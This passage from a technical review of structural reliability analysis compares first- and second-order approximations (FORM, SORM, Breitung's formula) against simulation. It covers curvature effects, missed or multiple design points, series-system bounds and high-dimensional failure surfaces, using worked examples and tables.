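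Zhao and Ono had earlier tried to simplify SORM by replacing all the curvatures with their average. Their index needs only the sum of the curvatures, which an analyst can compute from the Hessian without rotating any axes. It is very accurate when the curvatures are similar, but it misses the effect of curvatures that cancel in the sum. With β = 2 and curvatures of 0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero and the method returns the FORM value, whereas Breitung's factor is (1.6 × 0.4)^(−1/2) = 1.25. Zhao and Ono acknowledged that every formula they tested, including their own, had significant errors on surfaces whose curvatures had mixed signs. They also noticed that some earlier formulas were considered accurate because their inventors had tested them with only three variables, too few for small curvatures to add up.

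The 2021 comparison ended with three engineering problems: a slider-crank mechanism, a roof truss and a cantilever beam with 19 random variables. The second-order formulas were much more accurate on these than on the harsher test surfaces, though FORM had a large error on the cantilever. Keeping the full quadratic expression did not always improve accuracy. For the slider-crank, replacing the true surface with a paraboloid changed the probability by 0.06%, while replacing it with the full quadratic changed it by 0.2%. For the cantilever, the paraboloid changed it by 2.5% and the full quadratic by 5.2%.

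The Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula gave the most accurate result for the cantilever, with a total error of 0.23%. This was partly luck, because the formula's own error in evaluating the paraboloid nearly cancelled the paraboloid's error of about 2.5%. An analyst without a simulation to compare against could not have known that the two errors had opposite signs.

### Frames, soils and sums of loads

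Whether FORM overestimates or underestimates the failure probability often depends on which input has the long tail. Huang and Griffiths (2011), in *Observations on FORM in a simple geomechanics example*, studied a drained soil element whose strength depends on its cohesion and friction angle. They compared FORM with direct integration over the failure region and found that FORM overestimated the failure probability when the variables were lognormal.

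Lognormal cohesion and friction make the soil's strength a sum of exponential-like terms in standard normal space. For a fixed load, the region where the strength falls short is therefore convex and lies entirely beyond the tangent plane, so FORM counts some safe cases as failures and its estimate is too high. In the beam example, the load was lognormal instead, so the surface curved the other way and FORM's estimate was too low.

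In the second part of *New Approximations for SORM*, Zhao and Ono give one example where FORM overestimates the failure probability and one where it underestimates it. In the first, the load is normal and the resistance has a lognormal part, and FORM's probability is a third too high. In the second, failure means that the sum of two independent, exponentially distributed loads exceeds a limit, and FORM gives just over half the true probability. With 20 such loads, FORM's probability is nearly 100 times too low because 19 curvatures add up.

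The table sets these cases beside the beam, the circle and three others.

| Case | FORM | Breitung | Exact or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam with lognormal load | 0.0050 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| Partly lognormal resistance (Zhao and Ono) | 0.0054 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 |
| Sum of two exponential loads (Zhao and Ono) | 0.0055 | 0.0103 | 0.0100 |
| Three-variable test function (Barbato and colleagues, 2010) | 0.240 | 0.165 | 0.129 |
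| Concrete frame (Barbato and colleagues, 2010) | 0.0203 | 0.0209 | 0.0221 |
| Concrete frame (Barbato and colleagues, 2008) | 0.0203 | 0.0223 | 0.0262 |
| Outside a circle of radius 3 | 0.00135 | none | 0.0111 |

The Breitung values for Zhao and Ono's two cases follow from the distances and curvature radii they report. For the exponential loads, Zhao and Ono attribute to Breitung a reliability index equivalent to a failure probability of 0.0125, but that value comes from the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula. This refinement of Breitung's formula is less accurate than the original here because its exponential approximation to Φ(−β − t) never falls below the true value and is far too high when a negative curvature makes t negative.

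The concrete frames are closer to real engineering. *New Multidimensional Visualization Technique for Limit-State Surfaces in Nonlinear Finite-Element Reliability Analysis* (Barbato, Gu and Conte, 2010) models a two-storey reinforced-concrete frame pushed sideways until its concrete and steel behave nonlinearly. The frame counts as failed if its roof moves more than 14.4 cm. The model has 14 random variables, 13 for the materials and one for the load.

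Although the materials are highly nonlinear, the limit-state surface is almost flat, with βκ at most 0.046 in absolute value. FORM's estimate was 8% lower than the result from 150,000 simulation runs. Breitung's formula closed about a third of that gap, and the Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula, which gave 0.0211, closed a little more. The simulation's standard error was about 0.0004, so Breitung's value still differs from the simulation result by roughly three standard errors, which is probably not due to chance.

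The simulation also had problems. The finite-element program failed to converge over much of the failure region, and the researchers had to rerun those cases with smaller load steps. Simulation is usually the benchmark in these comparisons, but here the researchers first had to decide how to handle the runs that did not converge.

*A New Hybrid Reliability Analysis Method* (2008), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Barbato, Gu and Conte, analyses a very similar frame. It reports the same FORM probability, 0.0203, but a reference value of 0.0262 from importance sampling. FORM was 23% too low this time, so the same FORM result can evidently have quite different errors. The Hohenbichler–Rackwitz formula gave 0.0257.

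The three-variable test function bends much more, with βκ = 1 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. FORM's estimate was nearly twice the reference value, and Breitung's was still 29% too high. But β for this function is only 0.71, far below what any building code would allow, and Breitung's formula was derived for large β, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work here.

Barbato and colleagues also studied a single-storey steel frame under ground shaking described by 500 random variables. The frame fails if its roof moves more than 4.8 cm. At the design point, the frame stays almost elastic for 4.9 seconds, then yields strongly in the last tenth of a second. The failure surface there has βκ values of 18, 3.9 and 1.1 in three directions and is nearly flat in all the others. Breitung's correction for those three curvatures alone would divide a FORM probability by 14.

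To estimate how often the frame crosses into failure, the calculation needed the probability between two such surfaces, one for each of two successive moments. The FORM-based estimate was far from the simulated one. Part of the gap came from treating successive crossings as independent, but the researchers traced most of it to the flat surfaces.

### When the curvature at one point misleads

A second derivative describes the surface only in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the design point. The failure probability comes from a region a few units across, where the surface can curve differently.

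For example, the surface y₂ = 3 + 0.2y₁⁴ has zero curvature at the design point, so FORM and every curvature-based formula give 0.00135. Numerical integration gives 0.00090, because the surface rises steeply a little way to either side. The second-order estimate is 50% too high because it uses only the curvature at the design point.

Numerical noise causes the opposite problem. The output of a finite-element program often contains tiny ripples, from rounding or from an iteration that stops slightly early. A second derivative is estimated by dividing a small difference between outputs by the square of the step length. With a step of 0.001, an error of one millionth in each output can change the estimate by as much as 4. A longer step reduces the effect of the noise but makes the estimate less local.

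Zhao and Ono used a test of this kind, which goes back to a 1987 paper by Der Kiureghian and colleagues. The smooth function is x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 5x₅ − 5x₆, and the noisy version adds 0.001 sin(1000xⱼ) for each variable. This changes the function by at most 0.006, which hardly affects the failure probability. But the second derivative of each added term swings between −1,000 and 1,000, while the smooth function's second derivatives are all zero, so a Hessian computed from exact derivatives would consist almost entirely of noise.

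Point-fitted SORM avoids second derivatives by fitting the paraboloid through separate points on the limit-state surface around the design point. Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang (1987) proposed it in *Second-Order Reliability Approximations*. They claimed that the result is insensitive to noise and partly accounts for higher-order effects, since the points lie far enough from the design point to reflect the shape of the surface.

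The surface y₂ = 3 + 0.2y₁⁴ shows why this helps. A parabola through its points at y₁ = ±1 has κ = 0.4, and Breitung's formula then gives 0.00091, almost exactly right. But the estimate depends on how far out the analyst places the points. Points at ±0.5 give 0.0012, and points at ±2 give 0.00056. The method doesn't identify the best distance, though it makes sense to place the points where most of the failure probability lies.

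Zhao and Ono's version does not need slopes either. It evaluates G at a central point and at two points along each axis, 2n + 1 points in all, and fits a quadratic without products of different variables. It then finds the design point of the quadratic, moves the centre there, and repeats. For the partly lognormal resistance, four rounds of five evaluations gave a probability of 0.004013; the exact value is 0.004020. In the noise test, the fitted second-order index was 2.2732 for the smooth function and 2.2734 for the noisy one.

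They recommend placing the points 0.1 to 0.5 from the centre, which is wide enough to step over fine ripples but still fairly local for a surface like the quartic one. Because the fit leaves out product terms, it can also miss a bend that appears only when two variables change together. Like FORM, it assumes a single design point.

Estimating the full Hessian by forward differences takes a further n(n + 1) model runs, or 380 for the cantilever with 19 variables. The 2021 comparison avoided these runs by building an approximate Hessian from the slopes already computed during the search. This added an average error of only 0.2% to 0.4% in its three engineering problems, but those problems were fairly smooth and had explicit formulas. If the slopes had been noisy, the approximate Hessian would have been noisy too.

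Barbato and colleagues extended the idea of fitting over a wider region. They used the curvatures only to find the few directions in which the surface bends most. In each of those directions they fitted a fourth-degree polynomial through five points spanning one unit on either side of the design point, and they treated the surface as flat in the remaining directions. They then ran the simulation on this fitted function, where each sample takes almost no computation.

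For the 2008 frame, fitting a single direction gave a failure probability of 0.0264, within 1% of the reference value. This took 2.6 times as long as FORM, while the importance sampling used for the reference value took about 1,100 times as long as FORM. Fitting two or three directions gave 0.0269, slightly further from the reference, so adding directions did not steadily reduce the error.

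## When there is more than one design point

FORM and every SORM formula above describe the limit-state surface around one point, so fitting a better curve there doesn't account for failures elsewhere. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives the example of a single component that can fail through too much stress or too much displacement. Finding both kinds of failure is hard because the region between them is improbable.

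### Leaving points out and missing the nearest one

Suppose a surface has k design points at the same distance β, each on a nearly flat stretch. Each contributes about Φ(−β), so the total is at most about kΦ(−β). An analyst who uses only one point underestimates the total by up to a factor of about k.

Using FORM at only one design point causes a modest error when there are two or three failure modes, but there can be many more. A machine with 100 independent parts, each of which fails when its own standard normal variable exceeds 4, has 100 design points at distance 4. FORM at one of them gives a failure probability of 1 in 32,000, but the machine's actual failure probability is about 1 in 316.

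Design points farther from the origin add less to the failure probability, especially when failure is rare. If the nearest point is at distance 3, another at 3.5 adds 17% to the probability. If the nearest is at 5, another at 5.5 adds less than 7%.

The error has no such limit, even with only two design points, when the search stops at a farther point and misses the nearest one. If the search stops at a distance of 6 and the nearest point is really at 4, the computed probability is 32,000 times too low. If the nearest point is at 3, it is 1.4 million times too low.

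### A search that goes the wrong way

Breitung gives a two-variable example, which he aimed at subset simulation, a sampling method that misses the nearer branch. It defeats a FORM search just as well. The limit-state function g is the smaller of

g₁ = 0.6 + 0.025(u₁ − u₂)² − 0.1(u₁ + u₂)/√2 and g₂ = 5 + (u₁ + u₂)/√2,

so the structure fails if either one falls to zero.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes this easier to see. Let s = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 measure position along the diagonal and d = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 position across it. Both are again independent standard normal variables, and the functions become g₁ = 0.6 + 0.05d² − 0.1s and g₂ = 5 + s. The first is zero on the parabola s = 6 + d²/2, whose nearest point is at distance 6. The second is zero on the straight line s = −5, at distance 5. In the original coordinates, the nearest points are (4.24, 4.24) and (−3.54, −3.54). (The coordinates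 printed in Breitung's preprint do not agree with his formulas.)

At the origin g₁ is 0.6 and g₂ is 5, so g and its slopes are those of g₁. Since g₁ falls by 0.1 per unit of s, the first step of the HLRF search moves 0.6/0.1 = 6 units along the diagonal. The search stops there because the point passes both stopping tests. FORM's estimate is therefore Φ(−6), about 1 in a billion. The straight branch on the other side has a probability of Φ(−5), about 2.9 in ten million, which is about 290 times FORM's estimate.

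The second branch can't be detected from the values the search computes. Along the diagonal, g₂ is smaller than g₁ only below s = −4. Above that, g and its slopes are the same as they would be without the second branch.

SORM makes the result worse. The parabola bends away from the origin with κ = 1, so Breitung's formula multiplies the FORM value by 7^(−1/2) and gives about 3.7 in ten billion, which is about 770 times too low. The curvature does not reveal the error either, because 1 + βκ = 7 is positive, as it should be when the point at distance 6 is closer to the origin than nearby points on the parabola.

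The search's outcome can also depend on how the analyst writes g, although Hasofer and Lind's distance does not. Dividing g₂ by 10 leaves the failure event unchanged, but g₂ at the origin is then 0.5, less than 0.6, so the search follows g₂ and reaches the correct point at distance 5 in one step.

### Two design points on one parabola

Several points can also lie on a single smooth surface. The standard example comes from Der Kiureghian and Dakessian (1998), in *Multiple design points in first and second-order reliability*:

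G = 5 − u₂ − ½(u₁ − 0.1)².

The surface is a parabola that peaks near (0.1, 5), with an arm on either side of the origin. Each arm has a design point. Barranco-Cicilia, Castro-Prates de Lima and Sudati-Sagrilo (2009), in *Structural Reliability Analysis of Limit State Functions With Multiple Design Points*, worked out what happens when one design point is missing.

| Design points used | Distance | FORM probability | Error |
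|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.74, 0.97) | 2.906 | 0.00183 | 39% too low |
| (2.92, 1.04) | 3.094 | 0.00099 | 67% too low |
| Both | | 0.00282 | 6% too low |
| Exact | | 0.00300 | |

Most of the remaining 6% comes from curvature, because both arms bend slightly towards the origin. Applying Breitung's formula at each design point and adding the results gives 0.00299.

Software can now do this automatically. OpenTURNS's *Use the FORM algorithm in case of several design points* searches the same parabola, finds both design points and adds their probabilities to get 0.00282.

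Starting from the origin, HLRF finds the nearer of the two points only because of the 0.1 in the formula. Without it, the search would stop at the top of the parabola, as all six algorithms did on the symmetric parabola that Santos and colleagues tested. The top is at distance 5 from the origin, so FORM's probability would be roughly 10,000 times too low.

Missing a design point can also lead a designer to make a structure less safe. Suppose the analyst of the original parabola has found only the left-hand point. The sensitivity factors there suggest raising the mean of u₁, which moves the average case away from that arm. Raising it by 0.5 increases the distance to the left-hand point from 2.91 to 3.38, and the FORM estimate at that point falls from 0.0018 to 0.0004. But the change also brings the right-hand arm closer, to a distance of 2.62. With both points included, the failure probability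 rises from 0.0028 to 0.0047.

This can happen with a tuned mass damper, another subject of Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's paper. The damper is a heavy weight on springs that sways out of step with a building and takes energy out of its motion. It works best when its natural frequency is close to the building's, and it becomes less effective if the building is stiffer or softer than expected. Failures can therefore lie in two opposite directions from the average case. An engineer who knew of only one might retune the damper to prevent it, making the other more likely.

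*Reliability of Uncertain Dynamical Systems with Multiple Design Points* (Au, Papadimitriou and Beck, 1999) studied structures with such dampers and found that several design points contributed significantly to the failure probability. *Treatment of Multiple Design Points in Reliability Methods* (1998) had reported the same for a ten-storey building. In both papers, an asymptotic approximation that includes every known design point gives a first estimate with little computation, and importance sampling then refines it.

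The sampling has to cover every point as well. On Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's parabola, if an analyst draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the left-hand point, only about 1 in 23 million will land beyond the tangent line at the right-hand one. The method is still unbiased in principle, because such a sample would carry an enormous weight, but in practice it never turns up, and the estimate settles near 0.0019 with a small apparent sampling error. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues instead drew from a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on each point, and weighted each distribution by the density at its centre. They obtained 0.00304, with a standard error of about 2.5%.

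### Combining the failure modes

Once the analyst has several design points, they can treat the structure as a series system, which fails if any of its failure modes occurs. For design point i, at distance βᵢ in the direction of the unit vector αᵢ, FORM's tangent plane gives the safety margin Mᵢ = βᵢ − αᵢ·u. The system fails if at least one margin is zero or negative.

The simplest estimate is the sum of the individual probabilities Pᵢ = Φ(−βᵢ). It can't be lower than the probability of crossing at least one of the planes, because it counts twice any case that crosses two planes. But this bound applies only to the planes, not to the curved surface they approximate. On the parabola above, the sum is 0.00282 and the true probability is 0.00300, because the parabola lies partly inside its tangent lines.

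To correct for double counting, the analyst needs the probability of crossing two planes at once, which depends on the angle between them. Both margins are linear functions of the same independent standard normal variables, so they are jointly normal, and their correlation is

ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ·αⱼ,

the cosine of the angle between the two design points as seen from the origin. The joint probability Pᵢⱼ is then a value of the two-dimensional normal distribution function. If the points are at right angles, the margins are independent and Pᵢⱼ is the product of two small numbers. As the angle shrinks towards zero, the failures beyond the farther plane increasingly lie beyond the nearer one too.

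A portal frame from the 1986 textbook by Madsen and colleagues shows the effect of these angles. The frame has two columns 5 metres high, joined by a beam, and carries a horizontal load H averaging 50 kN and a vertical load V averaging 40 kN. It can collapse in three ways: the columns fold sideways (the sway mode), the beam gives way in the middle (the beam mode), or both (the combined mode). At the sway design point, H is 105 kN, about twice its average, while the bending strengths involved are only slightly below their averages. At the beam design point, V is 103 kN and H has its median value.

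The directions to the sway and beam design points are almost exactly at right angles, with a correlation of 0.01, because different loads drive the two modes. The combined mode involves both loads, so it correlates with both sway (0.84) and beam (0.53).

In *Uncertain Multimode Failure and Limit Analysis of Shells*, Trần and Staat modelled a similar frame, made of three plates, with 300 shell elements. For each combination of loads and strength, their program computes the factor by which the loads must be multiplied to make the structure collapse plastically, and g is that factor minus one. They originally developed the method for shakedown analysis, which asks whether a structure under repeated loading settles down or keeps accumulating damage. The table compares the two models.

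| | Plane frame | Shell model |
|---|---|---|
| Sway mode | 0.00336 | 0.00102 |
| Combined mode | 0.00199 | 0.00060 |
| Beam mode | 0.00029 | 0.00027 |
| Sum of the three | 0.00564 | 0.00189 |
| Sum with overlaps removed | 0.00464 | 0.00140 to 0.00143 |
| Crude Monte Carlo | 0.00478 | none |

For the plane frame, the sway mode alone gives a failure probability 30% below the simulated one, and adding the modes' probabilities gives one 18% above it. Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues accounted for the overlaps between modes and got a result 3% below the simulated one.

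The range for the shell comes from bounds that Ove Ditlevsen published in 1979. They use only the individual probabilities and the overlaps between pairs:

P₁ + Σᵢ max(0, Pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ) ≤ P ≤ Σᵢ Pᵢ − Σᵢ maxⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

Here the sum on the left and the second sum on the right start from the second mode, and j runs over the modes before i. Each mode after the first adds only the failures that earlier modes have not covered. The upper bound subtracts only the largest overlap with an earlier mode, which may remove too little. The lower bound subtracts all the overlaps, which may remove too much because some failures belong to three modes. The order of the modes affects the result, and Trần and Staat report that starting with the most probable usually gives better bounds.

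In the shell model, the sway and combined design points are only 28 degrees apart. The two modes overlap by 0.00030, half the probability of the combined mode, so the combined mode adds 0.00060 − 0.00030 = 0.00030 to the sway mode's 0.00102. The beam mode overlaps with the combined mode by 0.000155 and with the sway mode by 0.000037. Subtracting only the larger overlap from the beam mode's probability leaves 0.00011, which gives an upper bound of 0.00143 on the total failure probability. Subtracting both overlaps leaves 0.00008, which gives a lower bound of 0.00140.

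Although the bounds are only about 3% apart, Trần and Staat caution that they enclose an approximation and that the true probability may lie outside them. Their second-order results suggest that this matters here. Correcting for curvature raises the probability of the combined mode from 0.00060 to 0.00110, which would make it more likely than sway, and lowers that of the beam mode from 0.00027 to 0.00017. The range of 0.00140 to 0.00143 includes neither correction and covers only the three modes that the search found.

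### Searching for the missing points

The oldest remedy is to repeat the search from different starting points. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) recommends random restarts to reduce the risk of overestimating the distance. If a random start leads to the missing design point with probability q, then m restarts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m.

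In Breitung's example, a search finds the nearer branch only if it starts where g₂ is the smaller function. About one in 25,000 starting points drawn from the standard normal distribution falls there, so 100 restarts would miss the branch 99.6% of the time, even though it accounts for 99.9% of the failure probability. If 100 restarts all lead to the same point, the analyst can infer that few starts lead anywhere else, but most of the failure probability could still lie elsewhere.

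Spreading the starts more widely helps a good deal here. Starts in about 31% of the square from −8 to 8 in each variable lead to the nearer branch, so ten starts drawn uniformly at random from the square would find it about 98% of the time. An analyst who did not know where the branch was would have to guess how wide to make the square.

Betz's *Multiple design points*, an entry in a software project's planning list, describes an example problem where a search from the mean finds the wrong point. Betz proposed a check that went beyond random starting points but gave it low priority, and the work is listed as not started.

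Der Kiureghian and Dakessian's method makes each new search avoid the design points already found. After the first search, the analyst adds a "bulge" to g. This is a smooth bump that is centred on the design point and is zero beyond a chosen radius. It makes g positive at the design point and pushes the limit-state surface outwards there, so the next search has to settle somewhere else. The analyst repeats this with each new point until no more turn up.

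It is hard to know when to stop searching. A bulge creates new nearest points around its foot, where the deformed surface rejoins the original one, and the search can converge on one of these. According to Trần and Staat, experience shows that this happens only when no genuine design point remains, so they used it as their stopping rule.

On the shell, with bulges of radius 0.4β, the first three searches found the sway, combined and beam points at distances of 3.08, 3.24 and 3.46 from the origin. The fourth stopped at 3.31, closer than the beam point. But it was 1.22 from the sway point, just inside the 1.23 radius of the bulge there, so Trần and Staat classed it as spurious. The fifth stopped at 4.07, inside the bulges around both the combined and beam points. They then ended the search and assumed that the structure had only three design points, as they had expected from the textbook frame.

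The radius of the bulge matters because genuine design points can be close together. The sway and combined points on the shell are 1.54 apart, so a bulge of radius 0.6β, or 1.85, around the sway point would have raised g at the combined point, which would no longer have been on the surface.

A bulge can also be too small to redirect the search. In Breitung's example, a bulge of radius 0.4β around the point at distance 6 extends only 2.4 units, so it leaves the slopes at the origin unchanged, and a second search from the origin would start in the same direction as the first. A bulge with a radius greater than β would cover the origin and could change that direction, but on the shell, a bulge that wide around the sway point would have covered both other design points.

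Barranco-Cicilia and colleagues used random jumps instead of slopes. Their search starts at the origin and accepts a jump only if it leads to a failure point with a higher density than the best one so far. After finding a design point, the search excludes a sphere around that point and starts again. HLRF then refines the rough positions. About 100 jumps gave starting positions good enough to find both design points on the parabola and all three on the plane frame, though the right answers for both problems were already in the literature.

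They suggest a sphere radius between 1 and 3. They used 3 for the parabola, where the design points are almost 6 apart, and 1 for the frame. A radius of 3 on the frame would have excluded the combined mode, because its design point is about 1.6 from the sway mode's.

In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) compare the bulge method to niching, a technique from evolutionary algorithms that keeps groups of candidate solutions around several optima at once. They base a sampling method on niching because existing adaptive samplers can also be led away from important failure regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that finding every significant region is harder when the regions are disconnected.

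Breitung proposes finding the lowest value of g on a sphere around the origin, then repeating the search on larger spheres until that value reaches zero. In his example, the lowest point on a circle of radius 4 is on the parabola's side, where g is 0.2, compared with 1.0 on the opposite side. At radius 4.89 the lowest point jumps to the opposite side, where g reaches zero at radius 5. Searching only near the previous lowest point would miss the jump, so the whole surface of each sphere has to be searched. Breitung admits that this takes more time, and it still relies on enough runs to find the lowest point on each sphere.

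Knowledge of the structure can help where a blind search fails. Madsen and colleagues knew the three collapse mechanisms of their frame, so they wrote a separate g for each and searched each one. The same approach solves Breitung's example, because a search on g₂ alone reaches distance 5 in one step. But it only covers mechanisms that someone has thought of. A list of plastic collapse modes, for example, leaves out a column that buckles or a foundation that slips. A single mechanism can also have two design points, as a mistuned damper does, so the number of mechanisms may not equal the number of design points.

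None of these methods can prove that the list of design points is complete. A finite number of runs leaves untested gaps, and g could fall below zero in any of them. To rule that out, the analyst would need to know how fast g can change. In Breitung's example, g is 0.6 at the origin, and its slope near there could be as steep as 1, the slope of g₂. Knowing only that, the analyst can use a run at the origin to rule out failure within a distance of 0.6, but the nearest failure is at a distance of 5.

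## Why high dimension breaks the approximation

Finding every design point does not guarantee a good estimate when a model has hundreds of random variables. Such models are common, because an earthquake record alone can take several hundred random numbers to describe. With that many variables, typical failures lie far from the design point, and a plane or paraboloid fitted there may be a poor approximation to the failure boundary near them.

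### Random points lie far from the origin

In standard normal space, the density is highest at the origin, but with many variables hardly any random points fall near it. A point's squared distance from the origin is u₁² + … + uₙ². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). The distance is therefore close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large n is. With 1,000 variables, 95% of random points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin.

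This happens because there is much more volume farther from the origin. With n variables, the density falls with distance r as exp(−r²/2), but the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows as r^(n−1). Their product, which is proportional to the probability of landing in the shell, peaks at r = √(n−1). Chiron (2023), a thesis on failure probabilities with many inputs, calls this shell the important ring. With 100 variables, a design point at distance 3 is much closer to the origin than this ring, and the chance that a random point lands within 3 of the origin is less than 1 in 10³³.

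Along any single direction, though, a random point's coordinate still follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls within 2 of zero about 95% of the time. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* (Alibrandi, Alani and Koh, 2015) describes the samples as concentrating where a very thin shell meets an "equatorial slab".

FORM is still exact if the failure surface is a plane. Suppose a structure with 1,000 variables fails when u₁ exceeds 3. The design point is (3, 0, …, 0). A typical failure has u₁ near 3.3 and ordinary values of the other 999 variables, so it is about 32 from both the origin and the design point. Almost no failures happen near the design point, but Φ(−3) is still the exact failure probability because failure depends only on u₁.

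### A hundred slight bends

The trouble starts when the other variables make a small difference each. Take a surface in 101 variables that bends away from the origin with curvature 0.02 in 100 directions:

y₁₀₁ = 3 + 0.01(y₁² + … + y₁₀₀²).

A circle of radius 50 has a curvature of 0.02. If the surface curved in only one direction, FORM's estimate would be about 3% too high. Moving 2 units sideways along one axis raises the boundary by only 0.04, so an engineer who plotted the surface one axis at a time would probably call it flat.

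A random point deviates in all 100 directions, so its total sideways distance is about 10. At that distance the boundary has risen by 0.01 × 10² = 1. The boundary is near 4 for most random points, so the failure probability is closer to Φ(−4) than to Φ(−3). The table gives results for this surface and for its mirror image, which bends towards the origin with curvature −0.02 in every direction.

| | Bending away | Bending towards |
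|---|---|---|
| FORM | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| Breitung | 0.000073 | 0.0298 |
| Hohenbichler and Rackwitz | 0.000056 | 0.0403 |
| Adhikari's large-n formula | 0.0000374 | 0.0238 |
| Near-exact calculation | 0.0000371 | 0.0239 |

FORM's estimate is 36 times too high in one case and 18 times too low in the other, even though the two surfaces have the same design point and the same β, and look nearly the same close to that point.

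Breitung's formula removes most of the error but is still too high by a factor of 2 on the first surface. It replaces Φ(−3 − t) with Φ(−3)e^(−3t), where t is the rise of the boundary, and this works only when t is small. Between t = 0 and t = 1, Φ(−3 − t) falls by a factor of 43, Breitung's exponential by a factor of 20, and Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's version by a factor of 27. With a few gentle curvatures, t stays near zero and the difference hardly matters, but with 100 of them, t is almost never near zero.

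FORM's error remains large even when the same total curvature is spread over more directions. If the surface bends in m directions with curvature 2/m each, every curvature tends to zero as m grows, but the average rise stays at 1. The true probability tends to Φ(−4), so FORM's error tends to a factor of 43.

### A formula for many small curvatures

Breitung's theorem covers the limit as β grows with the number of variables fixed. In *Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions*, Adhikari (2004) studied the limit as the number of variables grows. He extended the result the next year in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions*, where he traces the concern about high dimension to two 1979 papers. One of them, by Fiessler, Neumann and Rackwitz, showed that the failure probability for a given β can change considerably as the dimension rises.

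The derivation starts from the paraboloid. Let aᵢ = κᵢ/2 be half of each curvature, and collect these values in a diagonal matrix A. The structure fails when

yₙ ≥ β + U, where U = a₁y₁² + … + aₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁².

Since each yᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, U has mean Σaᵢ, which is Trace A, and variance 2Σaᵢ², which is 2 Trace A². If U is a sum of many small terms and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal. Adhikari shows this by expanding the logarithm of U's moment generating function in powers of the a's and dropping everything beyond the second power. Then yₙ − U is approximately normal too, with mean −Trace A and variance 1 + 2 Trace A². The chance that it exceeds β is

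p ≈ Φ(−β₁), with β₁ = (β + Trace A)/√(1 + 2 Trace A²).

For the surface that bends away from the origin, Trace A is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and Trace A² is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The new index, β₁, is 4/√1.02 = 3.96, which gives a failure probability of 3.7 in 100,000. If the signs of the curvatures are reversed, β₁ is 2/√1.02 = 1.98 and the probability is 0.024. When both traces are near zero, β₁ is close to β and the result is close to FORM's.

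The formula also has a geometric meaning. Adhikari rescales U into a standard normal variable Y, which reduces the problem from n variables to two, yₙ and Y. In the plane of these two variables, the curved surface becomes a straight line, and β₁ is the distance from the origin to that line. This is in effect FORM, applied after adding up the effects of all the small curvatures.

He calls this the strict formulation, and offers a "weak" one for cases where n is not large enough. Breitung's exponential matches Φ(−β − t) at t = 0. The weak formulation matches it at the value of U that contributes most to the failure probability, which is about 0.92 in the example. The resulting index is β₂ = (β + Trace A)/(1 + 2 Trace A²), and the probability is

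p ≈ Φ(−β₂) exp(β₂ Trace A − 2β₂² Trace A²) × Π(1 + 2β₂aᵢ)^(−1/2).

For the 100 curvatures of 0.02 this also gives 0.0000374. With small traces it reduces to Breitung's formula.

Adhikari compared both versions with Monte Carlo simulation on exactly parabolic surfaces, for β from 0 to 6. He used 10,000 samples of U at each β and calculated the remaining normal probability directly. He plots the results as curves, but the errors at β = 3 are easy to calculate for evenly spread curvatures.

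| Number of curvatures | Trace A | FORM too high by a factor of | Breitung too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 26 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 38 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 3,600 | 10 |

Both of Adhikari's formulas matched the simulation with 200 and 500 curvatures. In the case with 500, the largest aᵢ is only 0.008. With 35 curvatures, the weak formula was accurate but the strict one was not, especially at high β. For evenly spread curvatures, the strict formula's estimate is about 10% too high at β = 3 and 55% too high at β = 6.

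These surfaces were all exact paraboloids that bend away from the origin, so, as Adhikari says, the comparison tests the probability formulas but not the error from fitting a paraboloid. He also notes that when β is large, the paraboloid tends to fit better, but U needs more variables to behave like a normal variable.

Adhikari wanted a definition of "high" dimension that did not depend on how fast computers happened to be. For a tolerated error ε, he puts the border at

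n_min = 4β²/(9ε²)^(1/3) × (Trace A³)^(2/3).

On this definition, 50 variables can be many in one problem and few in another, depending on β and the curvatures. However, the criterion's printed formula does not match his reported values. For ε = 0.01 he reports n_min = 176 for the case with 35 curvatures, and 220 for a case in the 2004 paper with 100 curvatures and Trace A = 2. The printed formula gives only about 21 and 31, even at β = 6, the top of his range. It comes close to his figures if the last factor is (Trace A³)^(1/3). As printed, the strict version with 36 variables meets the criterion at β = 6, although the probability there is 55% too high. The derivation also understates the importance of the dropped terms, because it divides U by √n and then assesses them on that smaller scale.

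The size of the first dropped term is a more direct check. Including that term would change the logarithm of the probability by about (4/3)β₂³ Trace A³. For the 100 curvatures of 0.02, the change is 0.008, which matches the strict formula being about 0.8% too high. For the 35 curvatures at β = 6, the change is 0.6, which is too large to ignore.

The criterion n_min does not measure when FORM's index needs correcting, although Adhikari also uses it for that. A plane has no curvature, so its n_min is zero and any number of variables counts as high, even though FORM is exact. FORM's error depends mainly on Trace A, which is half the sum of the curvatures that Ditlevsen and Madsen used to define "almost plane".

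### When the surface changes shape on the way out

Adhikari's correction relies on the curvatures at the design point still holding about 10 units away, where typical failures occur with 100 variables, or more than 30 units away with 1,000. Nothing guarantees that they do. Consider the surface

y₁₀₁ = 3 + 0.0001(y₁² + … + y₁₀₀²)².

The boundary's curvatures are all zero at the design point, so FORM, SORM and Adhikari's formula all give 0.00135. Numerical integration gives 0.00005, 27 times lower. Point-fitted SORM would also miss most of this error, because moving 3 units along any one axis raises the boundary by just 0.008. In two dimensions, a boundary has to bend noticeably within a few units of the design point to cause an error this large. Here it bends very little along each axis, and the bend becomes large only when many variables move together.

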